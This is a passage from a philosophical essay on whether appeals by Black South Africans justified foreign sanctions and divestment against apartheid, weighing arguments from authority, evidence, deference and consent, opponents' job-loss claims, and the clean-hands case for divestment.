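The argument depends mostly on the second step, that the speakers have the authority to decide for the people affected. A miner's job is partly his own business. If the ANC had no right to decide for him, a foreigner who followed the ANC still helped to substitute other South Africans' judgement for his. Speakers might have this authority because the people affected elected them, joined their organisation under rules that bind the minority, or could remove them. The decision must also fall within that authority.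 A church synod can settle what its clergy preach about sanctions, but not who keeps a job at a car plant.

Writers on just war theory, the body of principles about when and how states may fight, also require a "legitimate authority", but by this they mean that the government imposing sanctions must be entitled to act for its own people. Taken strictly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that test would make a private boycott a kind of vigilante justice, which many people would not accept. An appeal offers authority from the people whose struggle it is, so a shopper in London who holds no office can say that they have asked her to act.

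Some legal scholars judge sanctions mainly by whether the demand for them comes from the states that impose them or from people inside the target country. The law professor Shah (2025) objects in *Decolonizing Sanctions* that this is often hard to determine, because a population contains competing voices, some with ties to the sanctioning governments. Part of Venezuela's opposition, for instance, fought any easing of American sanctions. Whether a government wants to impose sanctions or avoid them, it can usually find someone in the target country who agrees. In the South African case, Washington could choose between Tutu and Buthelezi. The argument from authority requires first deciding who speaks for the population, and theories of informal representation, which concern people who speak for a group without holding any office in it, offer ways to decide.

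### Evidence

An appeal can matter even if the people who make it have no right to decide anything. A trustee in Michigan wants to do what is best for Black South Africans but does not know what that is. People who live under apartheid know things about it that she does not, and they tell her that economic pressure would hurt the government and that they can endure the hardship it would cause them. She now has more reason to believe that pressure would do more good than harm.

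An outsider should believe people who appeal for sanctions more on some matters than on others. A factory worker knows better than any economist abroad how long her family can live without her wage, whether relatives in the countryside could take in the children, and whether her neighbours would blame the government or the foreigners. But the worker may not know whether the cabinet will give in when foreign banks stop lending, or whether a sale of shares in New York will influence a company's directors. A banker might judge those questions better. COSATU's complaint that selective sanctions caused regional unemployment is strong evidence because it came from members who could see it happening. Its forecast that comprehensive sanctions would succeed where selective ones had failed was more of a guess.

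The existence of an organised appeal is also evidence that sanctions could work, whatever the appeal asks for. In *Dealing with Dictators*, the political theorist Chris Armstrong reports a finding by Kaempfer, Lowenberg and Mertens that sanctions are more likely to work where the target country already has a reasonably well-organised opposition. A resolution from a federation with hundreds of thousands of paid-up members shows that such an opposition exists. The trustee can therefore be more hopeful about South Africa than about the average dictatorship, though nobody can say by how much. Armstrong is still generally sceptical about cutting off trade with dictatorships. The most optimistic count he cites has sanctions failing at least twice as often as they succeed, and a reanalysis of the same cases put the success rate below 5 per cent.

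This argument requires speakers who are knowledgeable and sincere. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their views separately than if they all heard the same speech. Oppression does not guarantee sincerity or good judgement, and the speakers' own interests matter. A homeland leader, for instance, depended on Pretoria for his budget.

If the trustee treats an appeal as evidence, she must also listen to Black South Africans who opposed sanctions, since they lived under the same system. She may also overrule the appeal if she finds better evidence. She is still the one deciding, though with better information, so the paternalism objection still applies.

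### Deference

Kolers (2016), in *A Moral Theory of Solidarity*, defines solidarity as "political action on others' terms". On his account, someone in solidarity acts as the others direct even when her own conscience disagrees, whereas an ordinary ally works with others towards a goal they share.

Donahue (2018), in a review that shares the book's title, sets out the reasoning:

1. Everyone owes everyone else equity, a bare minimum of equal treatment. This is what Kant called a perfect duty, one that leaves no latitude about when or how to fulfil it.
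2. Conscience is a poor guide to injustices that one does not suffer, because it is mainly concerned with keeping one's own hands clean and tends to shut out unfamiliar facts.
3. Equity therefore requires outsiders to take the side of whoever the system treats most inequitably. They must accept those people's judgement both about how the injustice works and about how to fight it, and must share their fate if the injustice continues.
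4. If Black South Africans ask for sanctions, outsiders must support sanctions.

Kolers models deference to the oppressed on the obedience that people owe to a legitimate authority, but he justifies it differently. The oppressed can direct outsiders because the system treats them worst, even if nobody elected them. Speakers must belong to that group or report its judgement faithfully, and the group must have reached a settled judgement.

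Kolers allows two exceptions to deference. Before the plan is settled, outsiders may argue against it in private. They may also refuse to take part if the plan would directly harm people who are worse off than those who made it. The second exception could have mattered in South Africa. A unionised metalworker in Johannesburg was badly off, but a woman in a homeland who fed her children on the money he sent back was worse off, and she had no union. If sanctions would cost her that money and she had not asked for them, Kolers's theory gives an outsider a reason to hold back. The requirement to share people's fate raises a separate difficulty, because a student in California who deferred to the ANC's judgement and voted for divestment shared very little of what followed.

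Woods and Hobbs (2023), in *The Normative Demand for Deference in Political Solidarity*, find similar expectations throughout present-day activism, usually with little argument behind them. Their term "normative demand for deference" refers to the expectation that allies will defer to people with lived experience of an injustice. They trace this expectation to a dilemma that deference seems to resolve. An ally who stays neutral risks siding with the oppressor, while one who speaks for the oppressed may silence them again. In their example of a university strike, young lecturers on insecure contracts ask a professor with decades of job security to stay on her side of the picket line. She thinks the university is not such a bad place to work, but the demand implies that she should distrust this feeling, keep it to herself and do as the lecturers ask.

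It is easy to agree that she should believe the lecturers about what insecurity is like, but harder to agree that she should let them decide what is right. Woods and Hobbs point out that if somebody told her that justice to the students required her to break the strike, she would be at fault for not thinking about that advice herself. Donahue asks why one cannot accept the victims' diagnosis without accepting their remedy, and finds no answer in Kolers's book. That question seems to me decisive for South Africa. An American could believe everything Tambo said about hunger in the homelands and still doubt that ending air links would relieve it.

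In *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference*, on the Blog of the APA, Brooks Kirchgassner argues that outsiders should sometimes follow the lead of the oppressed but remain responsible for their own political judgement. He also reports an objection by the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò that people who try to defer to the oppressed usually end up deferring to whoever is already in the room. In London and Washington in the 1980s, those people were exiles, visiting clergy and the occasional homeland leader, but rarely miners.

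### Sixty who accept and forty who refuse

Suppose sanctions will close a factory in Port Elizabeth, and all 100 of its Black workers will lose their jobs. Sixty accept the loss to help end apartheid, and forty refuse. To make the case for consent as strong as possible, suppose also that the sixty understand what they are accepting and that nobody has pressured them.

If sixty of a factory's hundred workers consent to sanctions that would close it, they waive their own complaints but not those of the other forty. Even if ninety-nine consented, the hundredth would have waived nothing, and the factory cannot close only for those who agreed. This is a problem for justifying sanctions by consent, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that consent is unlikely to justify all the harm that sanctions do to innocent people.

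The gap is wider once children are counted. If each worker supports two children, 300 people live on the factory's wages and only 60 of them, one in five, have consented. Small children cannot consent, and although parents take risks on their behalf, as every striker with a family does, a parent's power over a child's interests is limited. A mother can decide that the family will eat more cheaply for a year in the hope of a freer country, but not that her child will go hungry.

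The forty who did not consent are also unlikely to be a random selection, because people who refuse a loss are often the ones it would hurt most. Gordon uses American figures to make the point that the same loss hurts some people more than others. Taking $1,000 from a family with savings is a nuisance, while taking it from a poor family may leave them without heating for a winter. Under apartheid, the workers without long residence in the city had the most to lose. If the forty include most of these workers, they will bear much more than 40 per cent of the harm.

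A body with authority over its members can bind the minority to a majority decision. If all 100 workers belong to one union, and it holds a fair ballot under rules they all accepted on joining, the forty who lose can complain to the union but have much less to say against outsiders who respect the result. Unions bind their minorities in this way whenever they strike. A survey showing the same sixty–forty split among workers who belong to no union doesn't bind the minority, because nobody agreed beforehand to go along with it. But few would think that even a fair ballot settled the matter if sixty skilled men with other job prospects voted to close the factory, sacrificing the livelihoods of forty cleaners who had none.

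**What evidence adds.** No number of witnesses can waive someone else's right, but the vote may help an outsider judge whether closing the factory would hasten the end of apartheid. Suppose each worker has a 55 per cent chance of being right about this and decides independently. The forty votes against cancel forty of the votes in favour, leaving a surplus of twenty. Someone who began with an open mind should now put the odds that the sixty are right at (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. Those odds are so high mainly because the workers are assumed to decide independently. If they simply follow five shop stewards, who split three to two, the odds fall to about 1.2 to 1. In a country with heavy censorship, where most workers heard the case for sanctions from the same few people, the true odds were probably nearer the lower figure. The calculation also covers only the effect on apartheid, so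 the forty may agree that sanctions will shorten it and still be right that the closure will be worse for them.

**Proportionality.** An outsider who goes ahead has to explain whose good justifies the forty losing their jobs. If it is their own, she faces the paternalism objection again, because they have considered their own good and disagree. If it is other people's, she is harming some innocent people to help others. Gordon objects in *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* that sanctions do this and treat people as mere means.

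The complaint has less force in South Africa than in most places. Gordon had in mind sanctions that make a population suffer until it turns on its government. Black South Africans did not need persuading to oppose apartheid and had no national vote to use against it. Sanctions were meant to put pressure on white voters, businesses and the treasury. Black workers' lost wages were mostly a side effect, and the traditional doctrine of double effect permits harmful side effects that are not out of proportion to the intended good. In Michael Walzer's stricter version, which most writers on sanctions use, whoever causes the harm must also make an effort to reduce it. A planner who was counting on unemployment to bring angry people onto the streets could not use double effect as a defence.

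The main writers on the ethics of sanctions would treat the forty quite differently from one another.

- Damrosch (1994), in *The Collective Enforcement of International Norms Through Economic Sanctions*, asks whether sanctions can be right when they penalise civilians and miss the elite. Her answer, according to the encyclopedia, is that innocent people may suffer if the law at stake is important enough, provided that the measures keep their suffering as low as possible. Her example is the prevention of genocide. A defender of the factory closure would have to show that apartheid was grave enough too.
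- Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers, in an essay of 1995, count consent as one justification but do not depend on it. They would allow sanctions to lower an innocent population's standard of living for a time in order to restore other people's more basic rights, as long as everyone keeps access to food, medicine and shelter. The forty could lose their jobs on these terms, but only if something stood between them and hunger.
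- Pierce (1996), in *Just War Principles and Economic Sanctions*, is stricter. He stresses the physical harm that sanctions do to innocent people and argues that a small military operation is sometimes preferable. He would aim sanctions only at people who had a part in producing the policy. Forty workers without a vote had none, so he would look for measures that reached ministers and officials instead.
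- Pattison compares sanctions with the alternatives. Innocent people will suffer whether outsiders impose sanctions, go to war or do nothing, and he thinks that sanctions are more likely to share out the suffering fairly.

Pattison's comparison is the most useful for South Africa, because doing nothing also had victims, among them the families whom the police were removing from their homes. But his conclusion depends on whom the sanctions harm. *Political effectiveness, negative externalities, and the ethics of economic sanctions*, a contribution to a later academic roundtable, holds that sanctions disproportionately harm opposition groups and marginalised people while the elite is protected. Where that happens, sanctions only move suffering from some of apartheid's victims to others. The measures that COSATU preferred, several of which fell mostly on whites, distributed the suffering better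 than closing a factory.

Consent still matters in this calculation. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher of war whom Pattison cites, holds that anyone who harms innocent people as the lesser evil must prevent substantially more harm than they inflict. Suppose, for illustration, that "substantially" means five times as much. If none of the 100 workers had agreed, closing the factory would have to prevent harm equal to 500 lost jobs. If sixty agreed, their losses would still count, but only one for one, and the figure would drop to 260. The appeal therefore makes the closure easier to justify but is not enough to justify it. Outsiders could lower the figure further by compensating the other forty. COSATU demanded that departing companies give notice and negotiate, which would have given the two sides a chance to arrange compensation.

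Most of this literature is about governments, which can close a factory by cutting off its trade. A single university that sells its shares does far less. If its sale raises the chance of closure by one in a thousand, the forty would lose, on average, a twenty-fifth of one job between them, and a fairly weak warrant may be enough to justify that. But a thousand universities could each reason this way and together close the factory, so a campaign that wants all of them to sell should justify the combined effect.

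### Permission and obligation

A boxer's consent permits an opponent to hit him but does not oblige anyone to fight him. Similarly, if Black South Africans consented to sanctions, they removed one objection to them, but foreigners still needed some other reason to act.

Authority also works mainly as permission. Even if the ANC was entitled to decide for Black South Africans, it had no right to give orders to a pension fund in Michigan. It could, however, withdraw its permission. Foreigners who had relied on its authority to impose hardship lost that warrant in September 1993, when Mandela asked for economic sanctions to end. On this argument, outsiders may decline a request to begin sanctions, but they need a new justification to continue them after being asked to stop. Someone who had treated the appeals as evidence would reconsider in light of Mandela's speech, treating it as further evidence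 that was very strong in this case.

Evidence can help create an obligation if the outsider already has a duty but does not know how to fulfil it. Suppose a university ought to do something for the people whose cheap labour raised its dividends. It might pay for scholarships, press companies for better wages or sell its shares. A well-informed appeal for divestment could make selling the only reasonable choice.

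Only Kolers derives an obligation from the victims' judgement itself, and he makes it a perfect duty, which leaves no latitude. By late 1987, Tambo was asking for immediate and total isolation, while COSATU was asking companies to negotiate before leaving. A trustee who accepted Kolers's theory could not have satisfied both requests in full, and would not have been free to choose between them. She would also have had legal duties to her pensioners. Donahue notes that the theory offers little guidance on such competing claims, whether they come from a state, a church or an employer.

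Shah argues that the right of peoples to self-determination, as anticolonial movements wrote it into United Nations resolutions, requires other states to stop trade and investment that help a colonial power exploit a subject people. She counts South African-style apartheid as colonial. States would have this duty even if nobody had appealed to them. An appeal would then have a smaller role, as a reply to the workers who ask why a foreign government should do its duty at their expense.

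## The case against sanctions made in the name of Black South Africans

Some Black South Africans, most famously Mangosuthu Buthelezi of Inkatha, objected that foreigners were acting at the expense of Black workers. In 1988 Buthelezi asked the crowd at a rally near Durban whether he was right to reject sanctions on their behalf, and more than 50,000 people roared that he was. South African History Online's *NO!NO!NO! Fifty Thousand Times*, an article from Inkatha's own magazine, *Clarion Call*, reports the rally and prints its resolutions. The crowd rejected Tutu's appeal, told him to consult Black people before he spoke for them, and asked Western governments to help create as many jobs as possible.

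A rally is poor evidence of what its audience thinks, and here Buthelezi worded the questions and the crowd was mostly his followers. The state also had an interest in the answer. In July 1991 the *Weekly Mail* revealed that the security police had secretly helped pay for Inkatha rallies in 1989 and 1990, and the foreign minister defended the money as part of the fight against sanctions. Still, Buthelezi did put the question to people who might lose their jobs, and the ANC could not hold such a meeting because it was outlawed.

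Lucy Mvubelo had a better claim to speak for factory workers. She became a dressmaker in 1941, and from 1962 to 1986 she ran the National Union of Clothing Workers, which had about 20,000 members, most of them Black, in the late 1970s. Members re-elected her in 1976–77 by 10,830 votes to 1,710. Strydom and Coetzer's *Lucy Mvubelo's Role in the South African Trade Unions* (2012) records that she had opposed boycotts since at least 1967 on the grounds that they would harm workers. In 1978 she told American businessmen in Houston that sanctions would also give the state a chance to move unemployed Black people out of the cities and into the homelands, which was a serious danger while the pass laws were in force.

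Mvubelo did want help from abroad. *My Plea International Labor Organization* (Mvubelo, 1973), an address she prepared for a conference in Geneva but never delivered, set out what workers' groups elsewhere could do to undermine apartheid. But her allies made her easy to dismiss. The South Africa Foundation, a pro-apartheid body, sponsored her 1979 American tour, according to *Lucy Buyaphi Mvubelo* (Haire, 2019). By 1984 the ANC and other activists were calling her a government collaborator, and somebody had bombed her home in Soweto. Opponents of sanctions, like the supporters whom the law threatened, could have reason to keep quiet.

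### Opponents with no factory wage to lose

Helen Suzman, a white liberal, was her party's only member of Parliament from 1961 to 1974. The Los Angeles Times' *A New South Africa Will Be Indebted to Helen Suzman's Courage* praises her long campaign for the victims of apartheid, but adds that young Blacks had grown critical of white liberals who seemed to dispense answers. Her case against sanctions was mostly about farm workers. *Listening to the silent majority* (Oltmans, 1990), a Dutch journalist's book against disinvestment, quotes an article she wrote for the *New York Times*. She wrote that fruit growers employed nearly a quarter of a million people, all Black or coloured, whose jobs would be in danger if North America and Scandinavia stopped buying the fruit. She also pointed out that South Africa had no dole and no food stamps.

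Ronald Reagan made a similar argument in a letter of 7 July 1986 (Reagan Library, *Folder 247*). He wrote that the sanctions the House of Representatives had approved "would hurt the very people we seek to help". He thought that closing American-owned businesses would put about 80,000 Black workers out of work. Two days later, Thatcher's minister Lynda Chalker told MPs that general sanctions would hinder peaceful change rather than speed it up (Hansard, 1986).

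Both governments wanted to keep their influence in South Africa. The Reagan Library's *U.S. Policy towards South Africa* (1986), a set of papers for a White House briefing, includes remarks by George Shultz, the secretary of state. He said that American companies there trained Black workers and paid for schooling, and he asked what influence the United States would have once it left. But he also put the American share of total investment in South Africa at about 1 per cent, and on that figure the United States would have only limited influence if it stayed.

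Companies that stayed said they were a force for reform. The American Chamber of Commerce in South Africa ran a newspaper advertisement in June 1986 demanding the release of political detainees and political rights for all. Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, had said in May that the best hope of resolving the apartheid issue was for American companies to remain, but in October the company announced that it was selling its South African business.

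Some Black Americans agreed with Reagan. *Black Conservatives and the Policy of Constructive Engagement, 1981-1989* (O'Connor, 2022) studies a small group that included the economist Thomas Sowell, the diplomat Alan Keyes, the public relations expert Robert Brown and Leon Sullivan, the minister who wrote the Sullivan Principles. They thought that investment, job training and education had served Black Americans well after slavery and would do the same for Black South Africans. Keyes also feared a war across southern Africa, and in the *Washington Times* he criticised people who faced that prospect with "grim resignation" as a necessary part of ending apartheid (Keyes, 1986).

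The philosopher Cornel West called these conservatives mere apologists for American foreign policy. O'Connor thinks this unfair, because their views belonged to an old tradition of Black self-help. But the comparison with American history is weak, because Black Southerners had schools and businesses for decades without being able to vote freely. They won the vote back only when the federal government imposed it on the Southern states from outside. Sullivan himself gave up on the Sullivan Principles in June 1987 and called on American companies to leave South Africa.

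### Whether jobs weakened apartheid

The opponents' best argument was that foreign investment gave Black workers power as well as income. Foreign investment builds factories, and factories need Black workers in the cities. Employers cannot easily replace workers they have trained, so those workers can form unions and win concessions by threatening to strike. Buthelezi told his rally that more jobs for Blacks strengthened the opposition to apartheid. Suzman wrote in the *Washington Post* in June 1988 that it was senseless to "blunt the only weapon" with which Blacks could improve their position, as South African History Online's *A Wrecked Economy Won't End Apartheid* reports. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, warned in *An Investment Strategy to Undermine Apartheid* that disinvestment would weaken Black unions and strengthen reactionary white workers.

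Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. The state gave Black unions legal recognition in 1979, and by 1985 they were strong enough to found COSATU. They could not have done so in a country without mines and factories. *Black Jobs Equal Black Progress*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times article, also credits economic growth with ending the pass laws and the rules that reserved skilled jobs for whites.

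But apartheid had long coexisted easily with economic growth. The economist Terence Moll, in *Mishap or crisis, the apartheid economy's recent record in historical perspective*, finds that the number of formal jobs grew fastest in the 1960s. In that decade the government outlawed the ANC, imprisoned its leaders and enforced the pass laws. It repealed those laws in 1986, in a decade when the economy grew by only about 1.5 per cent a year. Growth may have worked after a delay, but then those who defended it as a remedy needed to say how many more years it would take to end apartheid. Buthelezi complained that sanctions would bring years of suffering without freedom, but he did not say when growth would bring it.

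Unions could combine their bargaining power with outside pressure. South African History Online describes more than 100 interviews from 1988, mostly with people in organisations fighting apartheid. One union organiser said that the threat of disinvestment could be used to make companies improve conditions. COSATU, the most powerful result of Black industrial employment, evidently believed it could support sanctions without losing that power, though its complaint about unemployment from selective sanctions suggests that it saw the risk.

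Opponents also worried about the economy that a free South Africa would inherit. In remarks available on South African History Online, Oscar Dhlomo, the secretary-general of Inkatha, asked how anyone could expect to free prisoners by bombing their cell. South Africa's Catholic bishops shared this concern but still supported sanctions pressure. In a statement in the White House briefing pack, they said that economic pressure was justified and might have to increase, but that it should not ruin the economy and should cause as few job losses as possible. Dhlomo's comparison applies to measures that would wreck the economy, but not to milder ones.

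### Why workers did not strike for sanctions

*Black Jobs Equal Black Progress* argues that Black workers could have imposed sanctions themselves if they had wanted them, because they made up three-quarters of the workforce and worked the mines, railways and harbours on which exports depended. Since 1979 no union had called a strike to demand divestment, though some workers had struck because they feared losing out when foreign companies left. The article concludes that Black workers "vote with their feet by arriving daily for work". In South African History Online's *Who Is Right And Who Is Wrong*, Buthelezi drew the same conclusion from the queues outside foreign-owned factories.

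The argument assumes that Black workers who kept going to work were freely rejecting sanctions. Under the Internal Security Act, a strike for sanctions would clearly have been an offence. Mvubelo, who opposed sanctions, said in 1978 that Black workers had virtually no way to strike legally. Later reforms gave them a legal way to strike but did not protect their jobs. In August 1987 the mining companies dismissed about 50,000 men during a lawful strike over wages. *South Africa: Assessing Economic Vulnerability*, a classified CIA assessment, called strikes "obviously risky" for Black workers and their unions. It said the government would undoubtedly crush Black labour activism and, if necessary, cut off townships from food and water.

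Even without repression, workers queuing at the factory gate would be weak evidence that they opposed sanctions. A man who stays away from work loses his wage and barely affects South Africa's exports. He can reasonably want an embargo that applies to everyone and still go to work, just as someone can favour higher taxes without donating to the treasury.

The strike argument still has some force. Fear did not stop Black workers from striking over other issues, and in June 1988 the *Washington Post* described the strike movement as an increasingly important part of the Black struggle. If millions of workers had wanted sanctions above everything else, they would probably have held at least one large strike to demand them. The nearest thing was a chemical industry dispute, described in the *South African Labour Bulletin* in 1989, that covered 11,000 workers and might have led to a very big legal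 strike over disinvestment. Their union supported the disinvestment campaign, but its job was also to protect its members when companies left.

### Leaders who would keep their jobs

Evalina Diko had worked for 22 years at a British-owned pineapple cannery near East London, on South Africa's south-east coast, when it closed in 1989. She supported herself and five relatives. "These people dreaming of sanctions are going to make us starve," she told a newspaper. South African History Online's *The real cost of sanctions* reprints her words from a KwaZulu government publication. Mvubelo had made much the same complaint about Tutu in 1980, remarking that he had never worked in industry. Buthelezi told his rally that the spokesmen for sanctions were "answerable to nobody".

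This complaint was fair against Tutu and Tambo. Tutu would still be an archbishop even if every cannery closed, and he admitted that he supported sanctions in a private capacity. No Anglican diocese in South Africa had passed a resolution supporting them, according to Clarion Call (1988). But Buthelezi also attacked the president of COSATU, and wrote elsewhere that no COSATU spokesman answered to a mass membership. That was wrong, because delegates from COSATU's member unions had adopted its resolutions.

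The complaint also applies to most of the people who made it. An embargo did not threaten Buthelezi's salary or Suzman's, and Reagan and the chairman of General Motors had even less at risk. They could answer that people need more standing to impose a hardship than to ask others not to. Buthelezi said something like this when he told the crowd that he could not prescribe suffering for them unless they asked for it. But life without sanctions was also full of suffering, as Tambo had argued, and nobody had asked Black South Africans whether they accepted that. Diko's complaint is harder to answer than Buthelezi's because she was losing her own wage.

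### Choosing whom to hear

Buthelezi accused foreign campaigners of listening only to Blacks who agreed with them. He said in 1985 that when his emissaries went abroad for money, people told them to expect no help unless they also called for disinvestment. South African History Online's *My brothers and sisters... do you want disinvestment?*, another *Clarion Call* article, reports this but names no funder, so the claim rests on his word. If it is true, some organisations had a financial reason to support disinvestment, and their agreement should count for less.

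Buthelezi added that the loudest advocates of disinvestment wanted violence. A contributor to The Black Sash (1986), the magazine of a mostly white women's organisation against apartheid, disputed a similar charge. She had worked with American campaigners and had never heard them argue that economic collapse would hasten a violent revolution. Her experience doesn't cover every advocate, but Buthelezi offered his crowd no evidence for his claim.

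Opponents of sanctions chose whom to cite just as carefully as supporters did. Reagan (1986) told a friend in August about a "remarkable" letter from Buthelezi, whom he called the leader of all the Zulus, although many Zulus belonged to COSATU or the UDF. The White House briefing pack listed the Catholic bishops under a heading about their fear of job losses, although the bishops thought economic pressure was justified. GovInfo's *Suzman, Helen*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists the same article under her name on four days that August, while Congress was debating sanctions. An American who read only the people one side cited could learn very little about how many Black South Africans agreed with them. Opinion polls were the obvious way to find out, and opponents of sanctions cited them often.

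### Tutu's charge against the critics

Tutu thought many of these people had never cared about Black workers before. At Emory University in Atlanta in May 1988, he dismissed the argument that sanctions would hurt Blacks as coming from "those who suddenly decide they feel sorry for black people". His Inkatha critics are the source of the quotation, which appears in South African History Online's *Archbishop Desmond Tutu*. John Vanderveken, who led the West's largest trade union confederation, made a similar point about companies that stayed, telling the Los Angeles Times, "Cheap labor is what brings them to South Africa."

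Western governments had other reasons to oppose sanctions. *Recent Developments in the Sanctions Debate*, a paper from the South African Institute of International Affairs, reports British industry's estimate that a trade boycott would put about 75,000 people out of work in Britain. Reagan's chief of staff worried that America would have to buy its chrome from the Soviet Union. A South African business spokesman quoted in *Clarion Call* openly acknowledged that business had tried to improve the lot of Blacks "not necessarily for altruistic reasons", but because it needed customers.

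None of this is evidence of whether sanctions would hurt Black workers. Reagan's feelings about the women who worked in the cannery near East London would not determine whether it closed. A speaker's motive matters when we have to take his word for something, such as a forecast given without its reasoning, because he may be exaggerating. If he gives his reasoning, anyone can check it. Buthelezi made the same mistake of judging an argument by the speaker's motive when he attributed Archbishop Tutu's support for sanctions to hatred of capitalism.

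A better test of sincerity is whether a critic also objected when apartheid itself destroyed Black jobs. Mvubelo passes this test because in the 1970s she fought a law that limited how many Black workers a city factory could employ, and blamed it for thousands of lost jobs in the clothing industry. Tutu's charge was unfair to her and to Suzman, though it may have been fair to many people in Washington and London.

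### Counting the lost jobs

Politicians quoted large figures for the jobs that sanctions had destroyed or would destroy. Pascoe (1986) made one of the boldest forecasts in *South Africa Sanctions*, a short Heritage Foundation paper published the week Reagan had to decide whether to veto the sanctions bill.

| Estimate | Who made it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 637,000 Black jobs lost through American import bans | Pascoe, September 1986 | None given |
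| 210,000 Black jobs already lost | Buthelezi, 1988, in the Los Angeles Times | None given |
| 2 million more unemployed by 2000 | John Kane-Berman, South African Institute of Race Relations, 1988, in the Los Angeles Times | Forecast, with no workings given |
| 500,000 fewer jobs than without sanctions | Trust Bank, a South African bank, 1989, in South African History Online | Econometric model |
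| 1,100 jobs at one cannery | Press reports, 1989, in South African History Online | Count of the workforce |

Pascoe attributed almost 450,000 of the losses he forecast to a ban on farm imports. That is nearly twice the number of people Suzman counted on the fruit farms, and America was only one of South Africa's customers. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Sanctions on South Africa* later undermined his forecast. It found that sanctions had not severely damaged the economy and that most producers had found new markets, though it said that Black South Africans had felt the effects.

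Buthelezi's figure is smaller, but he turned it into up to 2.5 million people "devastated" by assuming that each worker supported as many as twelve relatives, where Pascoe had assumed five. Suzman published a forecast of nearly 8 million unemployed by 2000 without sanctions and almost 10 million with them, a difference that matches Kane-Berman's two million. Kane-Berman and Suzman probably relied on the same source, so their forecasts should not count as independent. Even on these numbers, about four-fifths of the unemployment would have come without sanctions.

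The Trust Bank estimate deserves more attention because it had a method. The bank's economists compared the actual economy with a hypothetical one without sanctions or disinvestment, and included knock-on effects. Chris van Wyk, who ran the bank's parent company, explained that most of the half a million missing jobs had never been created, rather than lost. The result therefore depends on how fast the economy is assumed to have grown without sanctions. Moll shows that growth had been slowing since 1974, long before the main sanctions, so a model that assumed a quick recovery would overstate their effect.

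Later economists also had difficulty separating the effects of sanctions from those of other causes. *Output, Employment and Financial Sanctions in South Africa* (1990), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated how output depended on capital, skilled white labour and unskilled non-white labour. It found that each percentage-point fall in the growth of the capital stock lowered output growth by about 0.8 points, and that the fall in investment since 1985 had therefore significantly reduced growth, employment and real wages. But it attributed the fall in investment to political uncertainty, which the township revolt had increased, as well as to financial sanctions. The World Bank named other causes of slow growth in Black employment, including industries that used more machines and fewer workers, a shortage of white workers for the skilled jobs reserved for them, and the recession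 of the 1980s.

A newspaper report from October 1989, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, concluded that the loss of foreign bank loans had hurt South Africa more than any other measure. Banks, rather than governments, had decided to stop the lending in 1985, mainly because they thought the country a bad risk. The governor of South Africa's central bank said that the resulting outflow of money held growth to about 2 per cent a year, too little to keep unemployment from rising. Campaigners had asked banks to stop lending, but the revolt and the South African government's response to it might have frightened the banks off anyway.

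The opponents were right that economic pressure left Black workers with fewer jobs. The number lost was probably large, though nobody has a reliable total. If van Wyk was right about who lost out, most were young job-seekers who never found a first job. They could not have joined Mvubelo's union or COSATU, because unions enrol people who already have work.

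## The view that divestment needed no appeal

Nobody could have consented on behalf of those job-seekers. If an investor had needed the agreement of everyone at risk, she could never have sold a share. But a pension trustee in Michigan had a possible reason to sell that did not depend on what anyone in South Africa wanted. Her fund was profiting from apartheid, and she could decide that the fund should stop doing so.

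Wanting to stop profiting from apartheid is different from wanting to bring it down. An essay on boycotting Russia from the Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, gives two grounds for a duty to boycott. Collective pressure can protect oppressed people, and taking part in an evil can be wrong in itself, even if refusing makes nothing better. The author finds the first ground far more plausible. But the second is attractive to an investor because it requires no forecast of job losses or the government's reaction, and seemingly no appeal from Black South Africans.

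### The clean-hands argument

Zohar (1993), in *Boycott, Crime, and Sin*, drew this second idea from a medieval dispute over the Book of Genesis. Jacob's sons kill the men of Shechem after the son of the town's ruler rapes their sister. Maimonides thought the townsmen guilty because they had acquiesced in the crime, and Zohar connects this view with a full embargo, which holds a whole population answerable for its government. That fits South Africa badly, since most of the population had no vote. Nachmanides replied that it was not for Jacob's family to bring another people to justice. On the approach that Zohar takes from him, outsiders must only avoid taking part in the wrong themselves, directly or indirectly. This is the "clean hands" approach, and for an investor it runs roughly as follows:

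1. It is wrong to contribute knowingly to a grave injustice or to profit from it.
2. A company operating in South Africa pays taxes that help to fund the police who enforce apartheid, and it profits from labour that apartheid keeps cheap.
3. A shareholder supports the company with her capital and receives part of the profit.
4. She therefore ought to sell her shares.

None of these steps involves a request from the victims. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument also shifts the burden of justification. Writers on sanctions usually assume that cutting off trade is a harm that must be justified, but on Zohar's view the person who keeps trading must justify doing so.

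The second step is weaker than it looks. Ó Laoghaire (2023), in *Let Slip the Dogs of Commerce*, finds a dilemma in the same reasoning about companies that stayed in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. If any contribution to a wrong makes someone complicit, then so does paying taxes to a government with some unjust laws, and few people think they must stop paying tax. If only a significant contribution counts, one without which the wrong would have been smaller, then most companies are not complicit. A very large employer might be complicit, but a pension fund that owns a thousandth of it almost certainly isn't.

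The third step has a problem peculiar to shares. Someone who buys a share second-hand pays its previous owner, so the shareholder mostly profits from the company and does little to finance it. Selling doesn't entirely end the profit, because the price reflects the dividends that buyers expect. A trustee who sells at the full market price receives her fund's share of apartheid's future profits as a lump sum. To avoid profiting from apartheid, she would have to give some of that money away. She could also keep the shares and give away the dividends, as Merck and Pfizer did when they stayed in Russia and promised their profits there to relief work in Ukraine.

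The encyclopedia raises two further objections. The first is that Zohar counts sellers as accomplices even if they only suspect how the buyer will use the goods, which many people would reject. This matters little for South Africa, where the government published its race laws. The second is that some goods serve both good and bad purposes. Oil fuels tanks and heats homes, and a factory in Port Elizabeth paid tax to the government and supported Black families.

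These objections leave the argument strongest against new loans to the South African state, which gave it money directly, and against sales of equipment to its police. The argument is weakest against owning second-hand shares in a carmaker or a food company, the kind of shares that many of the universities and pension funds were asked to sell.

### No right to another's investment

A simpler defence is that nobody has a right to someone else's continued investment, so the trustee needs no special reason to sell. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, treats a private refusal to deal with someone as an exercise of economic freedom, and a law that forces others to refuse as a violation of it. Armstrong, who is not a libertarian about trade, also holds that individual boycotts need little justification and that government-enforced bans need more.

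This view seems right about shares. If the trustee sold her shares in the carmaker because she expected the price to fall, nobody would think she had wronged its workers. It would be strange if she could sell for a better dividend elsewhere but not for reasons of conscience.

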